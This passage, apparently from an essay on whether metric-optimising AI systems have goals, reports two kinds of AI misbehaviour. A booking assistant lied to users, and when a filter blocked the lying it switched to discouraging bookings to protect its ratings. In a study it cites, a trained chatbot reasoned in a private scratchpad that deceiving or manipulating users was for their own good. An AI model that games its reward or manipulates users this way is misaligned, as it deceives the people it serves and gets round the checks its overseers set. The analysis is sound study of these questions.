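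The opposing view is that there is a goal, and it lies in the metric or in the company that chose it. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a definition of this kind, adapted from earlier work on causal diagrams. A system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so increases its expected reward. The definition doesn't require beliefs or desires, and it helps predict what happens when someone intervenes. When the filter stopped the booking assistant from lying, the assistant began to discourage bookings, which also helped its ratings. Someone who thought of the ratings as its goal would have expected something like this, but someone who saw the lie as an isolated fault would not.

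Supporters of the agentless view can answer that discouraging people was already one of the assistant's behaviors before the filter existed. Removing one successful variant left room for the next, as killing one kind of weed leaves room for another, and this requires no shared aim among the variants.

The case for saying the goal belongs to the company rests more on responsibility. People choose the metric, and they can change it when they learn what it does. Facebook's managers knew that reshares were spreading harmful posts and still judged the remedy by its effect on MSI. Calling that process agentless would make their decision look like an accident. But a company's aims explain the pressure better than the result. OpenAI wanted people to return to ChatGPT, but nobody could predict from that alone whether the chatbot would flatter them, ask more questions or become better at mathematics.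 They would also need to know which variants the loop tested and what its users rewarded.

A loop without a planner might also produce a planner, much as natural selection produced animals that plan. Williams and colleagues asked one of their trained chatbots to reason in a private scratchpad before it replied. It often wrote that manipulating or deceiving the user would be for the user's own good, although training had rewarded only its replies. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it. If it did reflect the model's reasoning, the chatbot would have become a planner in the sense used here. A company that later corrected the metric would then still have to check whether retraining had removed the plan.
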